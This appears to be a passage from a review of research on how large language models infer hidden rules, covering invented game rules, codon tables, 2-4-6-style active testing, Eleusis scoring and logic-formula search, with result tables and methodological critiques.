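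A rule's class is also a poor predictor of its difficulty in other kinds of task. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) tests models on formal-language tasks rather than on finding hidden rules. In it, o3 got 33% right for the simplest class, 21% for the next and between 22% and 29% for the three most complex.

The two reasoning models did by far the best on *InductionBench*. In the table's hardest setting, o1-mini found 37% of the rules, about half as many as o3-mini. The other four models found only 10% to 13%, although their prompts also asked for a chain of thought.

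### Four games with special rules

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, which was first titled *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*.

Models read transcripts of chess, Texas Hold'em, dice games and blackjack played with a mix of ordinary and invented rules. In chess, each of eight pieces had its own rule. A piece with an ordinary rule might move any number of squares diagonally, while one with an invented rule might move any distance in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically. In poker, one invented rule was that five consecutive primes, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 and jack, beat three of a kind. The models only had to state the rules. GPT-4o then compared each stated rule with the hidden one three times, and the majority verdict counted.

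The study compared four ordinary models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok-2) with four reasoning models (o3, QwQ-32B, Grok-3 mini and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1). Most of the eight models got over 90% of the ordinary rules right, but the reasoning models did worse than the ordinary ones on special rules in all four games. The R1 tested here was much smaller than V3, so Jin and colleagues later also tested o1 and a newer R1 on chess. These are the averages over the six ordinary and six special chess rules, in per cent.

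| Model | Reasoning model? | Ordinary rules | Special rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 99 | 41 |
| o1 | yes | 99 | 17 |
| o3 | yes | 99 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 93 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | yes | 97 | 17 |

With 150 tests of each rule, these gaps are far too large to be chance.

### How errors might build up

Jin and colleagues explain the result with a model of reasoning as a series of small questions and answers. Let *e*ₖ be the distance between the solver's belief and the right answer after step *k*. Then

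*e*ₖ = (1 − γα)*e*ₖ₋₁ − γε.

Here α is how well the step's question addresses the remaining error, from 1 for a perfect question to below 0 for a misleading one. ε is the random error in answering the question, and γ is how far the solver shifts its belief in response. All three can vary from step to step. If α is 0.8 and γ is 0.5, each step removes 40% of the remaining error and adds some noise. If α is negative, each step increases the error.

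The three kinds of mistake correspond to parts of this model. Splitting the task badly means a low α, solving a step wrongly means a large ε, and summarising wrongly means stopping after the wrong number of steps. With constant α and γ, the average squared error after *N* steps is

*E*(*N*) = *b*ρ²ᴺ + σ²γ²(1 − ρ²ᴺ)/(1 − ρ²), where ρ = 1 − γα,

*b* is the initial squared error and σ² is the variance of the noise. Jin and colleagues state that this curve is always U-shaped, so reasoning helps up to some best length and then hurts.

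The formula doesn't support that. With the values above, *b* = 4 and σ² = 1, the error falls from 4 to 1.69, 0.86 and 0.56, then settles near 0.39 without rising. If it starts below 0.39, it rises from the first step. The proof assumes that noise accumulates without limit, but each step also shrinks the noise left over from earlier ones. A U-shape can occur if γ changes between steps, but the model doesn't require it.

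Reasoning may still have a best length in practice. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that wrong answers often have longer chains of thought than right ones. The second finding is weak evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, since hard problems would produce both long chains and wrong answers.

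Jin and colleagues also sorted the errors of three reasoning models by hand. Depending on the game and model, 79% to 95% of the errors were wrongly solved steps, 3% to 14% were bad splits of the problem into steps, and 1% to 8% were wrong summaries. The most common problem was using arithmetic where it didn't apply. One model listed a chess piece's moves as (2, 8) and (2, 11), and the 2 in both moves was what the hidden rule required. It then derived a rule that the piece could go anywhere within a distance of about 8, which the second move contradicts.

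The label "misplaced" is debatable for the dice games, though, because a solver had good reason to calculate. All four special dice rules involve arithmetic, such as a prime total or a third die that differs from a pair by one.

### Prompts aimed at each kind of error

To reduce bad splitting, Jin and colleagues gave the models a template that told them to list the elements, propose rules and then check them. To reduce wrongly solved steps, they supplied a page of sample reasoning that avoids arithmetic. To reduce wrong summaries, they limited the output to 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and told the models to stop once the answer was clear. The table shows average accuracy on the special chess rules, in per cent.

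| Model | No change | Template | Sample reasoning | Length limit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 22 | 45 | 30 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14 | 18 | 36 | 17 | 41 |
| Grok-3 mini | 11 | 14 | 31 | 18 | 30 |
| QwQ | 9 | 10 | 23 | 14 | 22 |

The sample reasoning helped most, as one would expect if most errors occur in solving steps. But it also included an instruction to compare the hypothesis with earlier examples, which alone could account for much of the gain. Jin and colleagues measured only accuracy, so it is unclear whether each prompt reduced the kind of error it targeted. The poker template also contained a hint, the suggestion to look for "a prime number sequence".

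The length limit is the most relevant of the three because each model can be compared with and without it. All four models did better with the limit, and o3 did much better. This is the study's best evidence that long reasoning was part of the problem.

Jin and colleagues also tested this idea by asking GPT-4o to think step by step, and its average on special rules barely changed (41.3% to 41.6%). This is a much weaker test because the prompt told the model to extract the rule first and explain its reasoning afterwards, too late for the reasoning to affect the rule.

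### What the game scores leave out

GPT-4o was both the judge and the best model in the chess table. Three people checked its verdicts on 100 rules, and the majority agreed with every verdict. But o3 had written all 100 rules, so the check couldn't show whether GPT-4o judged its own wording leniently.

A bigger problem is that the judge saw the intended rule and the model's stated rule but not the transcript, so it could check whether the two matched but not whether the stated rule fitted the examples. In the paper's poker illustration, o3's rule is that the hand with more different ranks wins. This picks the right winner whenever five primes play against three of a kind, because the first hand has five different ranks and the second has three. GPT-4o's rule is that some pattern "likely based on prime numbers" can beat three of a kind, which is closer to the designers' idea but too vague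 to decide most hands.

The chess transcripts show only the start and end of each move, so even more rules can fit them. One hidden rule was to move in a straight line and then one square diagonally. A model stated it as a straight line and then one square vertically, which Jin and colleagues present as a correct analysis with a wrong summary. But the model's stated rule also produces the move it was analyzing, from c3 to f4, by going three squares across and one up. When the first part of the move is horizontal, the two rules allow almost the same destinations. A piece might move only three times in a transcript, which may not be enough to tell the rules apart.

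The prompt also instructed models not to write "perhaps" and to state only the rule that best explained the game. A model that found two rules that fit therefore had to pick one and could get no credit for the other. All the models received this prompt, so it can't explain the gap by itself. But it could have lowered reasoning models' scores more if they considered more alternatives, as o3's unintended rules in the ConceptARC study suggest they might.

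Jin and colleagues tried their combined prompt on 20 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, and o3's score rose from 9 to 13. Nine is surprisingly low for a model trained to solve such problems, so something else may have held o3 back.

### The same model with more or less reasoning

All eight models are now old, and comparing different models can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Varying one model's reasoning effort is a better test. In Helff and colleagues' study, GPT-5 mini solved far more of the hardest train puzzles at high effort than at low effort, but it produced more shortcuts. Sun and Saparov also found that techniques meant to improve reasoning, including training with verifiers, moderately improved models' explanations of fictional worlds.

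Some results from 2026 are closer to Jin and colleagues'. *MMR-Life* (2026) tests models on questions that combine several real-life images. On its inductive questions, a chain of thought lowered the scores of models without built-in reasoning, and a larger reasoning budget didn't help models with built-in reasoning. Longer reasoning did help on its analogy questions. *MMR-Life* suggests that induction may benefit from faster thinking, but doesn't test that explanation directly.

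*SyntaxBench* (2026) tested two models with and without reasoning on tasks that involve handling individual characters. Given one example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 90% without reasoning and 82% with it. With four examples, it scored 95% and 89%. Gemma4-31B scored about the same either way. These tasks don't ask for a hidden rule, and most were easy enough for the models that reasoning could improve their scores only slightly.

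The evidence suggests that the effect of long reasoning depends on the task. It seems to help when a solver has to search through many candidate rules and can check each one, as with the trains. When chess transcripts fit several rules, the solver can't check which one the designer meant, so searching longer may only turn up more unintended rules.

### Invented genetic codes and real chemistry

*On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested induction outside games with SIRBench-V1, a benchmark of three DNA tasks and four chemistry tasks, usually with five examples each. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4.1 and one reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

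In nature, each group of three DNA letters, called a codon, stands for an amino acid or marks where a protein starts or stops. Two of the tasks ask the model to translate DNA or to work out the codon table from examples. Since models may have memorized the real table, Lin and colleagues also made up random ones. Results on the real and random tables differed greatly when models had to state the table.

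| Model | Real table, % correct | Invented table, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69 | 10 |

Most of the success with the real table evidently came from memory. The reasoning model did best with the invented table, the opposite of the pattern in the games. But it had no advantage on a third task, which was to find how a DNA sequence had changed, for example by reversal.

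The invented codes are simple rules, because each codon has one fixed meaning. Reading the examples may be the harder part, since the DNA sequences in the translation task run to hundreds of letters. When Lin and colleagues held the total length of the examples fixed at 6,400 letters, all three models did better with 64 short examples than with four long ones.

Lin and colleagues also compared answering directly with stating a rule first and then applying it. Stating the rule lowered the average over all seven tasks from 44% to 39% for Gemini, from 32% to 28% for GPT-4.1 and from 32% to 26% for Claude. GPT-4o had shown a similar drop in MIRAGE. Gemini reasoned before answering in both conditions, so its drop is an effect of writing down a rule rather than of reasoning. More than half of the drop for Gemini and Claude came from predicting chemical reactions, a task with only 30 items. The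 chemistry tasks are also doubtful tests of induction, because nobody could learn how chemists name molecules from five examples.

Qwen3-8B, a small model, was tested on the whole benchmark with and without reasoning. It averaged 17% with reasoning and 20% without. The drop came entirely from biology, where accuracy on changed DNA sequences fell from 27% to 3% and the model often hit its limit of about 32,000 tokens before giving an answer. Reasoning slightly raised its scores on the four chemistry tasks, so the lower average supports Jin and colleagues less than it first appears to.

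## Finding a rule by choosing one's own tests

A solver that sees only 1, 2, 4 cannot tell doubling from adding 1, then 2, then 3. Asking whether 5, 10, 20 also follows the rule would settle it. In some hidden-rule tasks, the solver can ask such questions, starting from an example and proposing further cases one at a time to learn whether each one follows the rule. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, the solver also chooses its own experiments.

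Choosing its own tests lets the solver eliminate rival rules, but it also has to pick useful tests, keep track of the results and decide when it knows enough. Cases that fit a rule are also weaker evidence for it than in the number game, where the examples were random draws. A solver that picks 8, 16 and 32 and gets three yeses still can't tell "powers of two" from "even numbers", because all three numbers fit both rules.

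### The 2-4-6 problem

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed 29 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule behind the numbers by proposing other sets of three. They learned whether each set followed the rule. They could announce a rule at any time and carry on if it was wrong. The hidden rule was "any three numbers in increasing order".

The example suggests a narrower rule, such as "add two each time". A solver with this guess might try 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24, and get a yes both times. Every set that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so the solver can go on like this forever without finding out that the guess is wrong. Trying 1-2-10 would reveal the mistake, because it gets a yes even though it doesn't go up by two.

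If the guess is "numbers that go up by two" and the rule is "numbers in increasing order", testing random sets that break the guess will rarely refute it. If each number can be anything from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 possible sets. Six of them go up by two and 120 are in increasing order, so only 114 of the 994 sets that break the guess, or 11%, would get a yes and refute it. A set like 6-4-2 gets a no under both rules, so it can't refute the guess. The solver is more likely to refute it by keeping the numbers in increasing order and changing only the steps between them.

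*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of the 29 people announced the right rule on their first attempt, and 21 found it eventually. Those who were right the first time had made 1.79 tests that didn't fit their current guess for every one that did. For those whose first announcement was wrong, the ratio was 0.24.

### Positive and negative tests

A positive test is a case that should get a yes if the current guess is right, and a negative test is one that should get a no. Whether a test is positive depends on the guess, not on the answer it gets. For example, the sequence 1-2-10 is a negative test of "add two each time" but a positive test of "increasing numbers".

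Researchers often call a preference for positive tests confirmation bias, which makes it sound like a mistake. In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed that whether it is one depends on how the guess relates to the hidden rule. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) sets out the possible relations, three of which can arise with guesses that fit 2-4-6.

| Guess | Hidden rule | Positive test that refutes the guess | Negative test that refutes the guess |
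|---|---|---|---|
| Add two each time (too narrow) | Increasing numbers | none exists | 1-2-10 gets a yes |
| Increasing numbers (too broad) | Add two each time | 1-2-10 gets a no | none exists |
| Three even numbers (partly overlapping) | Increasing numbers | 6-4-2 gets a no | 1-2-10 gets a yes |

Positive tests are the only way to refute a guess that is too broad. Wason's problem makes them look ineffective because it pairs a very broad rule with an example that suggests a narrow one. A solver who usually faces narrow rules could do well by testing positively, but that strategy would fail on Wason's problem.

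### Hidden categories of words

The 2-4-6 problem is probably in models' training data, so Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the numbers with words. In one game, the model is given "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", and the hidden rule is that all three are animals. The starting words come from a narrower category, in this case vertebrates. A model that guesses "vertebrates" and tests only more vertebrates will always get a yes. Testing three insects would also get a yes, which would show that the category is wider.

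The benchmark has 100 such games of up to 20 turns, and the hidden category is always animals, plants, food, artifacts or body parts. Twelve models each played every game, stating their current guess with each test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat found the category in 75% of games and GPT-OSS-120B in 68%. The best model without built-in reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, did so in 41%. Two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano (12%) and Qwen3.5-9B (21%), did worse than every model without built-in reasoning.

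Models that made more negative tests generally won more games. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between positive testing and success was −0.78. The same link appeared among individual games. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' regression, the odds of success were about eight times as high when 25% of tests were positive as when 75% were.

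The games' design explains some of this. Bertolazzi and colleagues chose starting words that lead to guesses that are too narrow, the one case where only negative tests can refute a wrong guess. For nearly every model, the guess was too narrow in more than half of all turns. Games with narrow hidden categories and broad first guesses could show the opposite link.

Each model also answered its own questions, through separate calls, so a wrong answer could have misled it. The regression found no clear effect of such errors, but it measured them poorly. A person checked only one test answer and one verdict on a guess per game. This is more likely to miss errors, though Bertolazzi and colleagues argue that it probably overstates the error rate. If a model answers 90% of tests correctly, a game with ten tests has a 65% chance of containing at least one wrong answer, but checking a single test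 would find one only 10% of the time. With so many games wrongly counted as error-free, the regression could easily miss a real effect.

Failed games also contained more guesses that only partly overlapped with the hidden category, according to labels from GPT-5-Mini. For GPT-5.2-Chat, the share of such turns was 27 percentage points higher in failed games than in successful ones. Many of these guesses were about spelling, for example that all the words start with the same letter. GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one spelling guess in 23 of its 25 failed games, and GLM-5 did so in 41 of its 42. The spelling guesses could be a result of failing as much as a cause. Failed games last longer, which gives a model more chances to try a spelling rule, and a model may turn to spelling because it has run out of better ideas.

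Failed games also had somewhat more guesses that shared nothing with the hidden category. Such a guess can't fit the starting words, since those belong to the category. Unless GPT-5-Mini mislabelled them, these guesses were failures to fit the given examples, like GPT-4's claim that K has curves, and checking them against the starting words would have been enough to reject them.

### Deciding when to announce a rule

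Eleusis is a card game from the 1950s in which one player invents a rule about which cards may follow which, and the others try to work it out. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, turned it into a test for a single player with 26 rules, such as "only red cards" or "colours must alternate". On each turn the model plays one of the 12 cards in its hand and learns whether the rule allows it. It also states its best current rule, gives its confidence from 0 to 10, and decides whether to announce the rule officially. A round lasts up to 30 turns, and the score for finding the rule is

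31 − (turns taken) − 2 × (wrong announcements).

A model that finds the rule on turn 10 after one wrong announcement scores 19. If wrong announcements reduce the score to zero, the round ends.

A second model translates each proposed rule into code, and a program compares it with the hidden rule in 100 simulated continuations of the game. This check accepts some rules other than the intended one. If the hidden rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card was red, only red cards can follow, so "only red cards" counts as correct.

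Each model played every rule three times. The original report covered 12 models, and an updated version from Louapre's employer, Hugging Face, covers 15. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score (17.3), followed by Claude Opus 4.5 (17.0) and the open-weight Kimi K2 (16.2). GPT-5.2 Pro found the rule in 97% of rounds, more than any other model, but came fifth. It made only 0.13 wrong announcements per round, but once it had the right rule, it waited an average of 4.6 turns to announce it. GPT-5.2 was nearly as slow. On the hardest quarter of the rules, it succeeded in 81% of rounds, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored higher. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 instead announced many wrong rules.

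Louapre argues that such tendencies matter almost as much as the ability to find the rule. The benchmark's alternative score, which removes the penalty for wrong announcements and counts a rule as found as soon as the model states it, suggests a smaller effect. Using this score raised GPT-5.2 Pro's result by more than six points and some other models' results by less than three, but hardly changed the models' ranking.

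If a model's rule is right with probability *p*, announcing it now instead of next turn saves one point with probability *p* and loses two with probability 1 − *p*. Announcing now therefore gives a higher score on average if *p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 2/3. This threshold is an upper limit, though Louapre uses it as the best one. It assumes that waiting always saves the two points when the rule is wrong, but the next card may not expose the mistake, and the model would then lose the points a turn later. If the next card exposes a wrong rule only half of the time, the threshold falls to 1/2.

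A threshold helps only if the model's confidence reflects how likely its rule is to be right. When models reported 80% confidence, their rule was often right only about 20% of the time, and announcing a rule with those odds loses 1.4 points on average. Most models partly made up for this by seldom announcing a rule below a confidence of 8. At its low reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash announced only a third of the time even at a confidence of 9.

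Some of the overconfidence may come from how the benchmark counts. It checks the stated rule on every turn, so a right rule drops out of the count once the model announces it, while a wrong one can stay for many turns. Suppose a model holds right and wrong rules equally often, announces each right one at once and keeps each wrong one for four turns. It will be right on only 20% of its confident turns. If it kept the right ones for four turns too, the figure would be 50%, even though its judgement was no better. The two GPT-5.2 models waited longest and also had the most accurate confidence, which fits this explanation. Checking each new rule only once, when the model first states it, would remove the problem.

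Louapre did not analyse which cards the models chose to play, so these results can't show whether negative testing helped. He also had no human scores for comparison.

### A solver that chooses the best test

The best next test is sometimes a positive one, meaning one that fits the solver's current guess. Suppose the guess is "add two each time", but three other rules also fit 2-4-6: three even numbers, increasing numbers, and increasing even numbers. All four rules accept 8-10-12, so testing it would rule none of them out. Testing 1-3-5, which also fits the guess, eliminates two rules whatever the answer, because only "add two each time" and "increasing numbers" accept it. After a yes, 1-2-10 separates the remaining two rules, and after a no, 6-4-2 does, so two tests are always enough.

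*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) has 27 kinds of task, one of which asks for a hidden rule about three numbers. A solver can run a limited number of tests before committing to a rule, which a program then compares with the hidden one on all 1,000 possible sets of three numbers. Lorup built a reference solver that keeps a list of every rule that fits the results so far, picks the test that divides the list best, and commits when one rule is left.

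At three levels of difficulty, it found 100%, 100% and 89% of the rules. Lorup also made the tests in a fixed order and gave the results to the same analysis, which then found only 28%, 25% and 2%, so the choice of tests must have caused the difference. This is clearer evidence than any correlation that good tests matter, although it concerns how well a test divides the remaining rules, not whether the test is positive or negative.

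OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved the one puzzle it played at each of these levels. At three harder levels, it found 8, 7 and 4 rules out of 16, while the reference solver found 14 out of 16 each time. The samples are small, so the gap at the first of the harder levels could be from 6 to 69 percentage points. The reference solver also has the advantage of perfect memory and exact bookkeeping. The model may have chosen worse tests or drawn worse conclusions from good ones. Running the reference solver's analysis on the model's test results would show which.

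In the longest versions, a solver has to find a series of rules with one shared budget of tests, while older results disappear from view. GPT-6.1 Sol completed none of eight series at either of two lengths, and the reference solver completed all of them. These failures are mainly about memory and planning. Lorup read most of the model's failed attempts at long series of this and other tasks, and found that the model either hadn't noted results down before they disappeared or had noted them without the numbers.

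The faster DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 8%, 8% and 0% of the rules at the three harder levels. However, an output limit cut its reasoning short on about a quarter of its decisions in the suite's harder tasks. With a much higher limit and more reasoning effort, it solved 57 of 84 of those tasks instead of 32, so its low scores on hidden rules probably understate what it can do.

### Whether negative testing causes success

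Early models were poor at choosing their own tests. In *WILT* (2024), a benchmark based on Wason's problem, models could make up to 30 tests before stating a rule, and the best model found 26% of the rules. In a small pilot the same year, 11 models tried to find ten rules about lists of integers, starting from three examples of each rule. Nine found at most one rule, o1-preview found three and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found four. The prompt included repeated instructions to try to refute their own guesses, but the models did not do so consistently. Some responded to contrary evidence by adding special cases to a rule instead of dropping it. About a quarter of the failures were due to answers in the wrong format, mostly from smaller models.

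Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether better prompts could change this. Their starting examples fit at least four rules. For example, the numbers −9, 55, −71 are all odd, have mixed signs, include a multiple of 3 and have the largest in the middle. In each of 80 games, a model had up to 45 rounds in which to state a guess, test a set of numbers and get an answer.

One prompt, based on a method for training people to "think in opposites", told the model to take one property of its last test and propose a set with the opposite property. The other told the model that every set is either "DAX" or "MED" and asked for a rule for each. Sets that fit the hidden rule are DAX, and all others are MED. The table gives the percentage of games in which the model stated the right rule, and its ratio of negative to positive tests.

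| Model | Success: plain prompt | Opposites | Two rules | Negative per positive test: plain prompt | Opposites | Two rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 21 | 36 | 40 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 41 | 61 | 60 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 50 | 59 | 58 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 73 | 78 | 78 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
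| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 33 | 36 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no reasoning | 21 | 38 | 20 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, no reasoning | 11 | 16 | 14 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.34 |

The paper's headline result is that the prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the results for the six reasoning models alone, which averaged 42% with the plain prompt, 55% with the opposites prompt and 57% with the two-rules prompt. The five models without reasoning averaged 19%, 25% and 13%, respectively. Prompting for refutation therefore helped the reasoning models, while the others did slightly better with the opposites prompt and slightly worse with the two-rules prompt.

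Since each model played the same games with each prompt, the prompts must have caused the gains. It is less clear whether they worked by increasing negative tests. With the opposites prompt, QwQ's success rate rose by nine points, although its ratio of negative tests hardly changed. The two-rules prompt more than doubled that ratio but gave about the same success rate as the opposites prompt. GPT-4o did slightly better with the opposites prompt, even though it made fewer negative tests.

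All three Qwen3 models also succeeded more often with reasoning switched on, even though a smaller share of their tests were negative. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41% while its negative-test ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Reasoning had a mixed effect when the examples were fixed. When models choose their own tests, it may help them choose more informative tests of either kind, or draw better conclusions from the answers.

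The scoring allows another explanation, because a game counts as a success if any of the model's guesses is right, even one it later drops, and wrong guesses carry no penalty. A prompt that makes a model try more varied guesses could therefore raise its score even if its tests were no more informative. The ratio is also a rough measure of bias in these games, because many guesses overlap only partly with the hidden rule. If the guess is "all odd" and the rule is "largest number in the middle", the positive test 1-3-5 refutes the guess because it fits the guess but breaks the rule.

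The link may also run partly in the other direction, with a model's progress affecting which tests it chooses. A model stuck on a wrong rule will tend to keep running positive tests of it. In the word game, a model that has already reached "animals" may check that three tools get a no before it announces the rule. This check raises the share of negative tests in a successful game, even though it didn't help the model find the rule.

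Jhaveri and colleagues' training experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of how models choose tests. They collected the tests that Qwen3 models chose under the opposites prompt, along with the reasoning behind them, and trained the same models to produce both without the prompt. The training data left out the turns in which the models stated their guesses. After training, the models found about as many rules with the plain prompt as they had with the opposites prompt. They also improved at a different task, working out which objects switch on a machine, though less than when given an opposites prompt written for that task.

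However, the training also helped with mathematics problems, where there is no hidden rule to test. When the smaller model was told that its answer was wrong and could retry, it eventually solved 60% of one set of competition problems, compared with 33% before training. The training seems to have had a more general effect, perhaps making the model more likely to abandon its first idea. That could also help it find hidden rules, whichever tests it chose.

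A more direct experiment would split the work between two models. One would choose tests under the plain prompt or the opposites prompt, and the other would state the rule after seeing only the tests and answers. If the second model did better with the tests from the opposites prompt, the improvement would have to come from the tests themselves.

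## Rules written as programs and checked by machine

In the word-guessing games, some models stated rules that didn't fit even the words they started with. A computer can catch such mistakes if the model writes its rule as a program or a logical formula. The model proposes several rules, the computer runs each one on the examples, and the model revises its rules after seeing which outputs were wrong.

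### A small example with lists

Suppose a puzzle has three examples, in which [5, 2, 8] becomes [5, 8], [1, 7] becomes [7], and [4, 9, 3] becomes [4, 9]. A model might first propose two rules, "remove the first number" and "keep the numbers above 4". It writes each rule as a short program, such as `[n for n in numbers if n > 4]` for the second, and a computer runs both programs on all three lists.

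| Rule | [5, 2, 8] | [1, 7] | [4, 9, 3] | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | [5, 8] | [7] | [4, 9] | – |
| Remove the first number | [2, 8] | [7] | [9, 3] | no |
| Keep the numbers above 4 | [5, 8] | [7] | [9] | no |
| Keep the numbers above 3 | [5, 8] | [7] | [4, 9] | yes |

The second rule is nearly right. The computer reports that the rule turned [4, 9, 3] into [9] instead of [4, 9], so the model lowers the threshold from 4 to 3. The new program matches every example, and the search stops.

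But the designer's rule might have been "remove the smallest number", which agrees with the program on all three examples. That rule turns [6, 5, 9] into [6, 9], while the program leaves the list unchanged. The check guarantees only that an accepted program fits the examples. If the model also explains its program in words, the explanation may not fit even the examples, because the computer checks only the code.

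A longer search also makes it more likely that a wrong rule will pass. If each wrong rule independently has a 1% chance of fitting the examples by accident, the chance that at least one of 100 will fit is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Using more examples lowers this risk, and preferring simple programs can too.

### From program synthesis to language models

Computer scientists were alternating between building a candidate program and verifying it before they had large language models. Batzoglou (2026), in *Hypothesis Frontier*, cites such research from as early as 2008. In two papers from 2023, a language model proposed the candidates.

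In *Hypothesis Search*, Wang, Zelikman and colleagues had a model write several hypotheses in plain English. To save work, they narrowed the list, either by having the model summarise its hypotheses or by having people pick the promising ones. The model then turned the remaining hypotheses into Python programs. On ARC puzzles, this worked better than asking the model directly for the output grid.

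In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues had models propose rules, kept the rule that fitted best and asked the models to refine it. Results were strong when a program applied the rules, but much worse when the models had to apply the same rules themselves.

Claude Sonnet 4 later had the same trouble following rules in some ConceptARC puzzles. Running the rule as a program removes such errors from the answers but may not improve the model's own ability to follow the rule.

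### Formulas that pick out the right objects

*INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests the proposing step with rules in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "every" or "some" object. Each puzzle shows several small worlds of about 5 to 12 objects. An object can have property P or Q, relations R and S link pairs of objects, and some objects carry a label. The solver must write one formula that picks out exactly the labelled objects in every world.

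For example, if R means "manages" and S means "has lent money to", the hidden rule might be "everyone this person manages has lent money to someone with property P". In logical notation,

∀*y* (R(*x*, *y*) → ∃*z* (S(*y*, *z*) ∧ P(*z*))).

A formula solves the puzzle only if it gets every object right in every world, but any formula that does so counts, even if it looks nothing like the hidden one.

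Batzoglou chose the worlds to make unintended rules less likely. For each puzzle, a program started with about 1,500 rival formulas and accepted a new world only if it ruled out at least one remaining formula. The program also rejected puzzles that a formula without "every" or "some" could solve.

A formula can fit the given worlds by combining separate conditions for each, much like the lists of labels that passed the train checker. Batzoglou therefore measured each formula's size (roughly its number of symbols) and used five new worlds per puzzle to test the formulas that fit. The table gives results in per cent for the 375 puzzles in which the solver sees every fact.

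| Model | Fits all worlds | Fits and is at most 25 symbols longer than the hidden formula | New worlds right, if at most 1 symbol longer | New worlds right, if more than 1 symbol longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 50.7 | 46.7 | 97.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.7 | 19.5 | 88.7 | 14.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.1 | 17.6 | 84.8 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 83.6 | 53.3 |

More than half of GPT-5.2's solutions were more than 25 symbols too long. Grok 4 gave no usable answer to about a third of the puzzles, and Opus 4.6 to about a quarter. These counted as failures, so the two models' first two scores understate how well they did on the puzzles they answered. GPT-4o answered every puzzle and solved none.

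Longer formulas might predict worse only because hard puzzles produce both long formulas and bad predictions. To rule this out, Batzoglou compared different models' solutions to the same puzzle, excluding any that reproduced the hidden formula exactly. For 42 puzzles, some solutions were about the right size and others were longer. In these puzzles, the formulas of about the right size were correct on 86% of new worlds, and the longer ones on 9.9%.

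In a second version of the test, the formula must match every world marked "yes" and fail to match every world marked "no". GPT-5.2 solved 82.5% of these 200 puzzles, mostly with compact formulas. But its formulas of about the right size matched only 5.1% of new "yes" worlds, and the best result of any model was Grok 4's 12.9%. By design, the puzzle generator left two to four rival formulas that fitted all the "yes" worlds, and a formula only has to get one object wrong to fail to match a "no" world, as required. Many short formulas can meet those conditions, so a high score on this version is poor evidence that a model found the hidden rule.

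### Revising a formula from its errors

*Hypothesis Frontier* adds a search to the fully observed version. The model writes a formula, and a program checks it on every object and then tries to repair it. The program may add a condition with "and" if the formula picks out too many objects, or an alternative with "or" if it misses some. The program keeps the formula with the fewest errors so far and breaks ties by choosing the shorter one. The model's next prompt contains this formula and the objects it still gets wrong. The model gets at most six turns.

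For comparison, the same models answered the original question up to six times without feedback, and the program kept the best answer. The search did better in all nine comparisons, by 6 to 25 percentage points, although two of the differences could be due to chance. The next table covers five models on 64 puzzles chosen mainly for difficulty, with puzzle counts calculated from the published percentages.

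| Model | First answer fits | Repeated guessing fits | Search fits | Right on all new worlds: guessing | Right on all new worlds: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37 | 50 | 57 | 19 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24 | 36 | 52 | 18 | 21 |
| Grok 4.5 | 11 | 24 | 33 | 16 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6 | 16 | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 5 | 12 | 22 | 10 | 12 |

Much of the improvement over a first answer came from having the models guess again and a program pick the best guess. The search then added 48 fitting formulas across the five models, but the number that were right on all new worlds rose by only five, and for Grok 4.5 it fell. The search helped Kimi K2.7 Code more on a broader set of 300 puzzles, adding 49 fitting formulas and raising the number that were right on every new world by 13.

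One likely reason is that the search solved harder puzzles. In the cases that only the search solved, the model's first formula typically got 32% of the objects wrong. Adding conditions to fix particular objects can also easily produce a patchwork. Batzoglou acknowledges that the comparison can't separate the effects of feedback, repair and simplification. The program's repairs reduced the errors in 83% to 98% of the wrong formulas it worked on but made only 1% to 8% of them fit straight away, so the model usually had to continue from a partly repaired formula.

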